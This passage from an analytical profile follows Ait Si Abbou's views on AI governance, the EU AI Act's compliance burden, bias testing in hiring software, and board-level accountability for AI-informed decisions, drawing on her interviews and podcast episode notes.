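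Rules cost even careful companies money, because they must document their tests as well as run them. A large provider can spread this expense over many customers. Ait Si Abbou told HTGF that start-ups are good at building specialised products on foundations created by the technology giants. If only the giants could afford to comply, employers would have fewer products to choose from, and more employers would probably use the same one. The Act reduces this risk by letting smaller companies write simpler documentation, though they must still run the tests.

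### Her views as an executive and adviser

In 2020 and 2021 she talked mostly about the people AI might treat unfairly. Since joining FIEGE's board, she has talked mostly about how companies can make AI useful and keep control of it.

In the January 2025 interview with Egon Zehnder, she described how FIEGE chose among its employees' ideas for using AI. The company asked what the benefit was and for whom, how feasible the idea was, what data it involved and how much effort it would take. She named only some of the criteria, and treated data protection and ethics as part of the same central process. Still, her examples cover who gains from a project but not who might lose. She also continued to argue against short-term thinking, though in 2020 her reason had been equal opportunity. Now she said that investment in infrastructure may bring no immediate return, but "the cost of inactivity is higher",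 meaning the risk to a company's future competitiveness.

Her view of teams has hardly changed. She criticised Silicon Valley for often making technical decisions without ethical, anthropological, sociological or psychological perspectives. At FIEGE's first hackathon, mixed groups worked on a chatbot for employee services, and she said the technology and personnel departments came to understand each other's problems better.

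In May 2026 she launched *AI and the Executive Table*, a podcast for business leaders. The notes to an early episode, *People & Transformation*, describe culture as what people do when nobody is watching, not "what is written on a values poster". This resembles her earlier complaint about corporate responsibility reports. She has co-hosts, and the notes often summarise other people's research, so they are weaker evidence of her opinions than an interview would be.

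An episode of AI and the Executive Table on data governance comes closest to addressing the burden of rules. According to its notes, governance works only when it "protects value and speeds decisions", and employees find ways around it when it is only a compliance exercise. The advice is to start with low-stakes decisions, show where data come from, measure error rates and let people override the system. This would also slow the premature use of AI that she criticised in 2023. The approach is a reasonable answer to rules that produce only paperwork, but some safeguards do not speed anything up. A bias test that stops a product launch costs the company money to protect applicants, and a company that judged governance by its own gains might drop the test.

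Her demands on accountability have become stricter. In another 2026 episode of AI and the Executive Table, she and her co-host Pascal answered quick questions from their own experience. According to the episode notes, boards must urgently decide "who is personally accountable when an AI-informed decision goes wrong", and everything else is theatre until they have a name. This is far from making society as responsible as the developers, and it is more than the Act requires. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, but not to name one person who answers for each decision. In a legal study of the Act and corporate governance, Passador (2025) separates the duties of the different roles within a company because the Act leaves this division implicit.

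One risk of naming a single person is that a board may choose somebody to blame who had no power over the decision. The podcast makes a similar point about "AI champions", employees whom companies appoint to promote the technology without giving them time or formal authority. For hiring software, the accountable person would need the power to stop a launch when a test finds a 10-point gap, even if a competitor's product is already on sale.
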